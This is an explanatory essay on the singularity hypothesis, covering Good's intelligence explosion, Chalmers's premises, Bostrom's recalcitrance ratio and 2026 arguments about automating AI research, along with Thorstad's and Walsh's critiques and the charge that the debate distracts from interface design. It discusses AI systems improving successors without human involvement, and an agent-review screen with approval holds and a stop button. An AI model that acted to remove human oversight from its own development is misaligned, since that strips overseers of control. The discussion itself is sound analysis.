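# The singularity hypothesis and the charge that it distracts from interface design

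## What the singularity hypothesis and interface design are

The singularity hypothesis is the forecast that self-improving machines will bring change so fast and so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. The mechanism is called the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, at an increasing pace, until they far surpass human ability.

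Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the research field that studies how people use computers and how to design computers for use. Interface design is the related practical work of shaping what people see, control and understand when they use a machine. Some HCI researchers and designers hold that belief in the singularity hypothesis draws money, talent and care away from this work. To judge their complaint, a reader needs a fairly exact idea of what the hypothesis predicts, because people use the word "singularity" for several different claims, and some idea of what interface designers make.

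### Where the forecast came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician and founder of computing who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention thinking machines.

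I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early.

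Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* traces his first printed use of the idea to a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His better-known paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), which he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA, forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, so he gave a range of dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

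Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might, together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought von Neumann's earlier remark still referred to normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

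In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) drew on the history of technology to argue that progress speeds up because people use the methods of each technological stage to build the next. When one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, engineers find another and the growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He calculated that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

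Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, by 2029. He expects the singularity around 2045, a date he kept in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He calculated that date in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts reconstructed the steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spent 10¹² dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and one year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

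Kurzweil placed the singularity at the second of these points because he thought the first would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. As AI Impacts objected, it is unclear why a billionfold surplus should mark the break when matching the whole human species would not. The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's choice of threshold rather than from the hardware trend.

Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates also refer to different events. Vinge predicted when greater-than-human intelligence would first be created, by any means. Kurzweil predicted a merger in 2045, in which people extend their brains with millions of times more computing power than biology gave them. If machines overtook people without such a merger, Vinge's prediction would be fulfilled but Kurzweil's would not yet be.

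### Three claims that share a word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, as 1/x is at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the calculated density becomes infinite and the usual laws no longer apply. Writers on technology have borrowed it for at least three different claims.

One is steady exponential change, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Doubling every two years, for example, gives a factor of 32 in ten years and about a thousand in twenty. Such growth soon exceeds what people intuitively expect, but no point on the curve is special. The quantity is finite at every date, and the curve has the same shape at every point once it is rescaled. Kurzweil claims that growth is steeper than this, because the doubling time shrinks in his data, but he also says that the rates stay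 finite and that he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor.

In another sense, the singularity is a limit to prediction. Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. The analogy is to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which an outside observer cannot see. This claim is about what forecasters can know, and it does not by itself imply any particular speed of change.

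The intelligence explosion is a claim about cause and effect: better machines produce better machine designers, and so the pace rises. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separated it from a neighbour that people easily confuse with it, the speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very fast. He illustrated the speed explosion with an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and suppose that machines of human ability take over the research. Two years later they run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three. The intervals add up as

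2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Here, unlike with exponential growth, the sum does reach a true mathematical singularity, although Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process before infinity. But all that has exploded is speed. Vinge asked what would happen if someone ran a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. An intelligence explosion requires that the minds get better as well as quicker.

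People do hold these claims separately. Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity", accepts exponential change as something close to a law of history but rejects the limit to prediction. He wrote that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he went on to make many. A more cautious person could consistently accept exponential change without the other two claims. For example, an engineer who plans data centres might expect the price of computing to keep halving at a regular rate and budget ten years ahead on that basis. She thinks the future is predictable, and she may see no reason why machines should ever take over the design of machines.

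After several years of collecting arguments for and against the singularity hypothesis, Eden (2016) divided it slightly differently in *The Singularity Controversy*. In his view, every careful account combines acceleration, superintelligence (a later word for what Good called ultraintelligence) and a sharp break in history. He too found that some people accept only part of this combination. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts the acceleration and even the superintelligence, but sees them as one more step in the long growth of complex systems rather than a break.

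The dispute over interface design concerns the intelligence explosion. If people believe machines will soon improve themselves until they no longer need human help, today's screens and menus could seem unimportant. Hardly anyone cites cheaper computers as a reason to object to interface research, and a limit on what we can predict is not by itself a reason to fund one kind of work over another.

That idea depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that come after them. It comes in degrees. Self-improvement is partial when people still take part, as when engineers have an AI system write some of the software used to train its successor but choose the goals and check the results themselves, and full when no human takes part. Kurzweil had the full kind in mind when he summarised Good's idea as machines designing their next generation "without human intervention".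 Partial self-improvement can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, since each round may yield less than the one before.

### What HCI researchers study and what interface designers make

Jonathan Grudin, a human-computer interaction (HCI) researcher who spent many years working in AI groups, compared the two fields in *AI and HCI* (2009), a history of both. He explained that AI researchers concentrated on devising better algorithms, while HCI researchers concentrated on improving the use of existing ones. AI grew out of mathematics and engineering, and HCI grew out of psychology. AI researchers aimed to build an artificial rival to human intelligence, however long that took, while the HCI researchers he described wanted to improve applications that were nearing widespread use.

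The difference in origin explains the difference in method. According to Grudin, a central tenet of HCI is that nobody can design an interaction of any complexity by applying formal rules, so designers always have to test the interface on people, preferably early and often. For example, a researcher might ask twenty people to do the same task with two versions of a program, then record how long they take, what mistakes they make, and where they seem lost. The branch of HCI that Grudin described also took a special interest in people who use a computer by choice. These users will switch off a bad program that they would put up with if their job required it.

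The graphical desktop is the best-known product of interface design. Before it, a person moved a letter to a different folder by typing a command from memory, giving the file's name and destination, and a typo produced an error message or worse. On a graphical desktop, the person drags a small picture of the letter onto a picture of the folder and sees it land. HCI researchers use the term direct manipulation for interfaces like this, where the user acts on visible objects and sees the result at once. The computer need not be any more capable than before. Designers made many decisions about how it is used, such as what the pictures should look like, whether a deleted file should vanish or wait in a wastebasket, and how a person undoes a mistake. Grudin traces the first graphical user interface to Sketchpad, a program that Ivan Sutherland built as a graduate student in the early 1960s on a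 large government-funded computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

A second case is closer to the present dispute. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of actions towards a given goal with little or no guidance. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match four hundred invoices against orders and pay the ones that agree. She has to check its work, but using the agent would be pointless if she had to reread every invoice, so somebody has to design a screen for checking. The screen could list every action in order, which would be complete but nearly useless. It could instead put the doubtful matches at the top, show each invoice beside its order with the differing figures marked, and hold back any large payment until she approves it. It could also have a button that stops everything. An HCI researcher could compare two such screens by planting ten wrong payments among the four hundred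 and counting how many of the errors bookkeepers catch with each screen. Here again, the design changes how much of the agent's work a person can understand and correct, without making the agent more capable.

Interface design and the singularity forecast overlap. Vinge listed close human-computer interfaces among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and he called that route intelligence amplification. But most interface designers have more modest aims, such as helping a bookkeeper catch a wrong payment.

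### The two questions in dispute

The argument between believers in the singularity hypothesis and its critics in interface design involves two questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether machines improving machines will set off a runaway growth of intelligence, as the hypothesis predicts. The second is whether attention to this forecast takes away from useful work, as the distraction charge claims. To support the charge, its defenders need to show displacement, meaning that interface work lost money, people or attention because work on the singularity gained them. They also need to show that the lost work was worth more than what replaced it. The fact that many people talk about superintelligence is not enough to show either.

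Whether an intelligence explosion is coming and whether preparing for one distracts from interface design are separate questions, and any pair of answers is consistent. The familiar critic thinks that no explosion is coming and that people preparing for one could have been making hospital software usable. The familiar believer thinks that the explosion is coming, that preparing for it is among the most useful things anyone can do, and that interface research has lost nothing more important.

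The mixed positions are discussed less often but are equally consistent. A person can believe the forecast and still resent the attention it gets. If an intelligence explosion will happen in twenty years whatever anyone writes about it, a large literature on the subject may change nothing, while the public spends those twenty years with machines it cannot properly steer or check. Another person can think the forecast is wrong but harmless. Excitement about superhuman machines may bring money into computer science, and some of that money may fund HCI laboratories, which would help interface designers even if the forecast is false.

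The answers are connected in one way, because the value of interface work depends partly on what machines will be like in a few years. If agents soon do most clerical work, a better menu for a program that clerks now operate by hand will lose much of its value, while a better screen for checking agents may become more valuable. Evidence for or against an intelligence explosion is therefore relevant to how valuable the supposedly lost work was. But it cannot show whether any work was lost, which depends on budgets, hiring and what researchers chose to study.

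## The case for an intelligence explosion

The case begins with a two-sentence argument, and its supporters have spent sixty years working out what it assumes. Some of its steps are true by definition. Most of the disagreement is about the others, which are empirical claims or extrapolations from past trends.

### Good's argument

Good's first step is to infer that a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than they can. This is almost true by definition, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Thinking is clearly a large part of engineers' work, though a critic might reply that they also need factories, test equipment and money.

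Good's definition compares the machine with people, but an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people, it can exceed that limit and so design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine, and to the one after it.

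In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) pointed out that Good left this repetition implicit. Whether machines can keep repeating the step is an empirical question, because a machine might find one improvement and then run short of ideas or computing power.

Good's conclusion also depends on someone building the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought designers would first have to learn more about the human brain, human thought, or both. In 1965 he considered computers faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative. He also made the well-known remark that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

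Good's definition leaves another difficulty, because a machine that outdoes any single person may still be a worse designer than the several thousand people who work together at a large AI company. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a higher end point than Good did, describing an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that ends in systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Recent supporters answer the difficulty by assuming a very large number of copies of the machine, whereas Good wrote about one.

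### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument around three levels of machine intelligence. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that.

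Chalmers deliberately kept the dates loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Vinge's or Kurzweil's dates being right.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The claim that the brain is a machine is empirical, and most of biology supports it. The claim that people will succeed in copying or matching it is an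 extrapolation from scientific progress so far, and Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He set aside the dispute over whether machines can really think or feel by measuring intelligence purely through behaviour, since a system that gives superintelligent answers will change the world whether or not it is conscious.

The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by training on data, looks more extendible. Developers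 who reached human level that way could adjust the learning algorithm or extend the training.

If an extendible method produces AI, AI+ follows almost by definition. The open question is whether the first method to succeed will be extendible, and in 2010 Chalmers could only guess that it would be. The companies that now lead the field use machine learning and have improved their systems year after year by extending it, so if their approach reaches human level, his guess will have been a good one. An opponent could still suppose that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently.

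### The proportionality premise

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. Chalmers wrote it as a proof by induction, which proves a claim for the first case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. The first AI+ exceeds its maker by some margin. If every system can make another that exceeds it by at least that margin, a long enough series will reach superintelligence.

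Much of the proof follows from definitions. For example, the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker because Chalmers defines it that way. The substantive part is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

The argument depends heavily on whether the gains from one generation of machines to the next stay proportionally the same or shrink. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and passes a hundred times its starting level in the forty-ninth. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in the contrary case Chalmers described, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series begin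 with the same 10% step, so observing that step alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

Chalmers listed other ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence could have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be much better designers. He defended the thesis by pointing to differences among people. He suggested that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose critique the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* condenses, calls this an observational argument and does not think it is strong.

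The example shows that a modest difference in ability can have large effects. It cannot establish a proportion, because nobody has a scale on which Turing was a certain percentage more intelligent than his neighbour. Chalmers noted that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

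Chalmers also argued that the proportionality thesis has to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. Even this narrower thesis is an empirical claim about machines that do not exist yet, so its supporters have to extrapolate from people and present-day systems. Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a sequel, *The Singularity: A Reply*, and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

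Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence" for people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. His version applies to any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as skill in programming. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that skill could grow from one generation to the next. Other abilities would also grow to the extent that they correlate with skill in programming, or with the ability to build systems that have them.

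This version adds another empirical premise, about the correlation between abilities. A machine that was brilliant at writing software might be no better than people at settling a strike or running a hospital. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are optimistic about this. They expect that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

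### What might stop machines that could do it

Each of Chalmers's premises contains the words "absent defeaters". He used "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples would include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a law against the research, or a machine that was not motivated to build a successor.

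Chalmers counted only obstacles to using an ability as defeaters. If he had counted anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would have been only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns are not a defeater under his definition, because they would mean that the ability was missing, and then the argument itself would fail.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines able to continue would choose not to. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, whose consensus was that the United States government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. In 2026 the question is a matter of public policy. Noah Smith, on his economics blog Noahpinion, objected to proposals to slow AI development. He argued that if some level of ability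 sets off an explosion, halving the pace would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, and only a complete halt would prevent it. He does not believe anyone could arrange a complete halt, a political judgement that facts about machines could not confirm.

### Reinvestment and resistance

Chalmers asked whether gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom turned that question into one about quantities.

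Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an AI system that invests its thinking in finding better algorithms or faster hardware, which give it more or better thinking to reinvest. He called the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and compared the process to a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes slightly more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes slightly fewer.

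The comparison suggests that a small difference in returns could decide between an explosion and a fizzle, so researchers can look for evidence of what those returns are. Yudkowsky looked for it in the history of chess programs, computer chips and human evolution. Human brains are several times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he argued that larger and better-organised brains seem to have kept bringing good returns as humans evolved. This evidence is indirect, since natural selection works very differently from an AI company. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter, and he proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in so that others could check them against history.

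In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain takes. If effort doubles and the next gain becomes twice as hard, the pace stays the same, but if the gain becomes only 50% harder, the pace rises by a third.

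Bostrom's ratio of design effort to recalcitrance is true by definition, so the empirical claims concern how the two quantities change. At first people supply nearly all the design effort. Bostrom described a crossover after which the system itself supplies most of it, so that every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one. He thought recalcitrance might stay low at that stage, for example if developers had been missing one piece of software and then found it. The evidence for his case is weakest here, because nobody knows what will be hard for a machine that does not yet exist. The crossover explains why a long record of steady progress would not by itself rule out an explosion, since people produced that record while they were still doing most of the work.

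### What software minds add

A machine as capable as a human researcher would still work under different conditions, and supporters of the forecast rely heavily on these differences.

Speed is the most familiar part of the case for an intelligence explosion. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, estimates that today's AI systems work about ten times as fast as humans. Working faster shortens the time between generations of machines, which supports the "soon after" in Chalmers's premises. Speed does not itself improve the machines' designs, but Chalmers thought that a large increase in speed with a small increase in intelligence would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

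Machines also need no rest. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball forecast that most of the staff at leading AI companies will soon "neither sleep nor eat", because they will be software. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week. At ten times human speed, this comes to a little over forty human working weeks per calendar week, near Patel's figure of roughly fifty. Working around the clock speeds up research a great deal, but only once, because there are no more hours to add the next year.

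The number of copies of an AI researcher can keep growing. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* states that training an AI model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one. A company that has just trained an automated researcher therefore already has the computers to run a great many copies of it. Developers also keep finding ways to run more models on the same chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number has more than tripled each year over the past five years. If AI researchers made three years of such progress in one, the number of copies would grow 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), and 10 million digital workers would become 270 million.

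Copying the machine answers the difficulty with Good's single machine, since the copies can outnumber the human staff of any company. It also provides the growing design effort in Bostrom's ratio. But copies of one mind tend to have the same ideas, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one outstanding researcher can.

The remaining advantage is shared learning. A human expert takes decades to train, and most of what she knows is lost when she retires, whereas software can pass on its skills directly. The Future of Life Institute imagines groups of AI agents in which whatever one learns, all of them learn. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay, Patel called such advantages collective and said they have nothing to do with raw IQ, since people can copy, merge or distil AI systems (distilling means training one model to reproduce the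 abilities of another). Shared learning would spread each improvement through the whole workforce almost at once. It is also the least developed of the four advantages, because systems that learn little from their work have little to share. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to his critics, Patel (2026) granted that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result.

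### The argument in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them unusual access to the facts and a stake in how people see those facts.

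A newer definition describes an intelligence explosion by its pace, as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good and Chalmers defined it by how intelligent the machines become. Under the newer definition, an explosion could begin before any machine surpassed people at everything and stop well short of superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software (the data, algorithms and code that developers use to build AI systems). Better hardware could also contribute to an intelligence explosion, but chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

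One paper estimates the size of an AI research workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ today.

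This extrapolation makes some large assumptions. It supposes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than present ones, and it counts all the computing power OpenAI could use to run models, much of which now serves customers. But even if the true number were a hundredth of the central estimate, it would still be 200,000.

The authors calculate that after full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The authors base this on data in which the price of a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between eight months and just over two years. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would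 take longer.

The paper responds to doubts that a larger workforce would matter by considering the reverse. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast, so more and faster researchers should speed it up. This argument is weaker than it looks because losing nine researchers in ten could stop essential work, while adding nine for every one already there might mostly produce duplicated experiments. The thought experiment makes some acceleration plausible but doesn't show how much.

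The paper acknowledges that diminishing returns slow the loop, as do limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as training runs that take months however many researchers are available. It suggests that the loop could overcome these frictions, but calls the evidence mixed and in places indirect, and reports that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion.

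They are more confident that AI research will be among the first kinds of work that companies automate. It takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. The authors extend a recent trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and suggest that by mid-2028 systems could carry out research projects lasting several months. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and said he held this view reluctantly.

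*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views of researchers who use AI tools. Some people think these researchers are in the early stages of Good's loop. Others see them as no more unusual than programmers who stopped writing machine code when better languages came along. Programming languages helped people write better programming languages, but no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues answer that AI systems can take over a growing share of the research itself, so that each improvement speeds up more of the work. Whether AI can take over nearly all of the research is an empirical question that the history of programming languages cannot settle.

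### Mathematics as a preview

Patel came to expect an intelligence explosion only in the second half of 2026, because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) recalled that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

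Patel attributes models' progress in mathematics to the fact that a proof can be checked as right or wrong, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. He points to competitive programming as another field where models had this kind of practice, and where they went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He argues that AI research is also checkable, because researchers can test whether a change makes training cheaper or produces a more capable model.

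Ord questions the mathematical half of the comparison. He sees AI systems starting to automate proofs, but very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this and uses it to support his own case. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, so a machine that only solves the problems it is given misses much of what they care about, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if no one understands why. Persistent trial and error, with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

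His example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central idea, attention, lets a model relate distant parts of a text to one another, and other researchers had already been using it. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing knowledge. If so, a tireless system that tried many such combinations might have found it first. But the right combination is easier to recognize in hindsight, and we can't tell from this example how many useless ones the system would have had to test.

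The analogy with mathematics is weakest on the cost of testing. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. Ideas in AI research can also be checked, but this requires training a model, which is sometimes slow and expensive. Chan and colleagues note that small, cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

Even if the analogy holds completely, it gives only a reason to expect machines that do AI research as well as the best people, which bears on Chalmers's first two premises. It does not show that each generation of such machines would be proportionately better at designing the next. People still directed the research that made models good at mathematics, so we can learn from that progress how fast a skill can improve, but much less about what happens when machines use a skill to improve that same skill.

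Informed people still give different odds. In late November 2026, Patel brought together two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, for a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both men thought even a 20% chance was high enough for governments to need a plan.

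## The case against the forecast

Many critics of the forecast expect AI to advance greatly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but thought an intelligence explosion improbable. He and the other critics in this section doubt that machines improving machines would quickly take AI far beyond human intelligence.

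### How much evidence the claim needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) supposes for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and focuses on how fast they would improve after that. Supporters expect them to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and soon. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Supporters therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and would be infinite at 18.

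Thorstad gives such a claim a low initial probability and thinks only strong evidence could raise it. Showing that explosive growth is possible, or that it has gone on for a while, isn't enough, because fast growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which it became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

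He also gives reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first, a single slow step can hold up a process, and chip designers are reaching physical limits because transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad does not think the standard arguments overcome these doubts. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and one early case cannot show what happens later. The comparison also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

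In Bostrom's ratio, growth is exponential if design effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance (the effort a given gain takes) stays constant. Bostrom gets faster, hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next gain. His evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He infers that each gain got easier by assuming that engineers' effort stayed roughly constant. But chip makers kept up the pace by spending far more on research, so the gains were getting harder.

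Supporters can reply that sudden accelerations have happened before. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years in the farming era, and has doubled every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. After another jump like these, it might double monthly or even weekly. Two jumps are a small sample, but they make a third seem less extraordinary.

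Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can retreat to a weaker forecast. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people, but he grants that some weaker claims about AI and the economy deserve serious consideration. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months, which doesn't require infinite growth. Thorstad's argument is strong against Bostrom's model, but it doesn't rule out a burst of very fast progress that fades after several doublings.

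### What is supposed to explode

An intelligence explosion is hard to define if intelligence is not a single measurable quantity. Walsh assumes for the sake of argument that it is, but points out that the shape of its growth depends on the scale. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so growth that looks explosive in one set of units can look steady in another.

In Hutter's chess example, a program improves steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1, so its score I rises towards 1 and then stops. If the same program is scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the score for perfect play is infinite. The second scale contains a mathematical singularity, although the program makes the same moves.

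Thorstad argues against the forecast by asking what units intelligence is measured in. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow even faster than exponentially.

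But the same objection about scales applies to the chess evidence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of winning therefore rise exponentially. Supporters can partly avoid this problem by measuring time instead, for example how many months AI developers take to make an advance that used to take them years.

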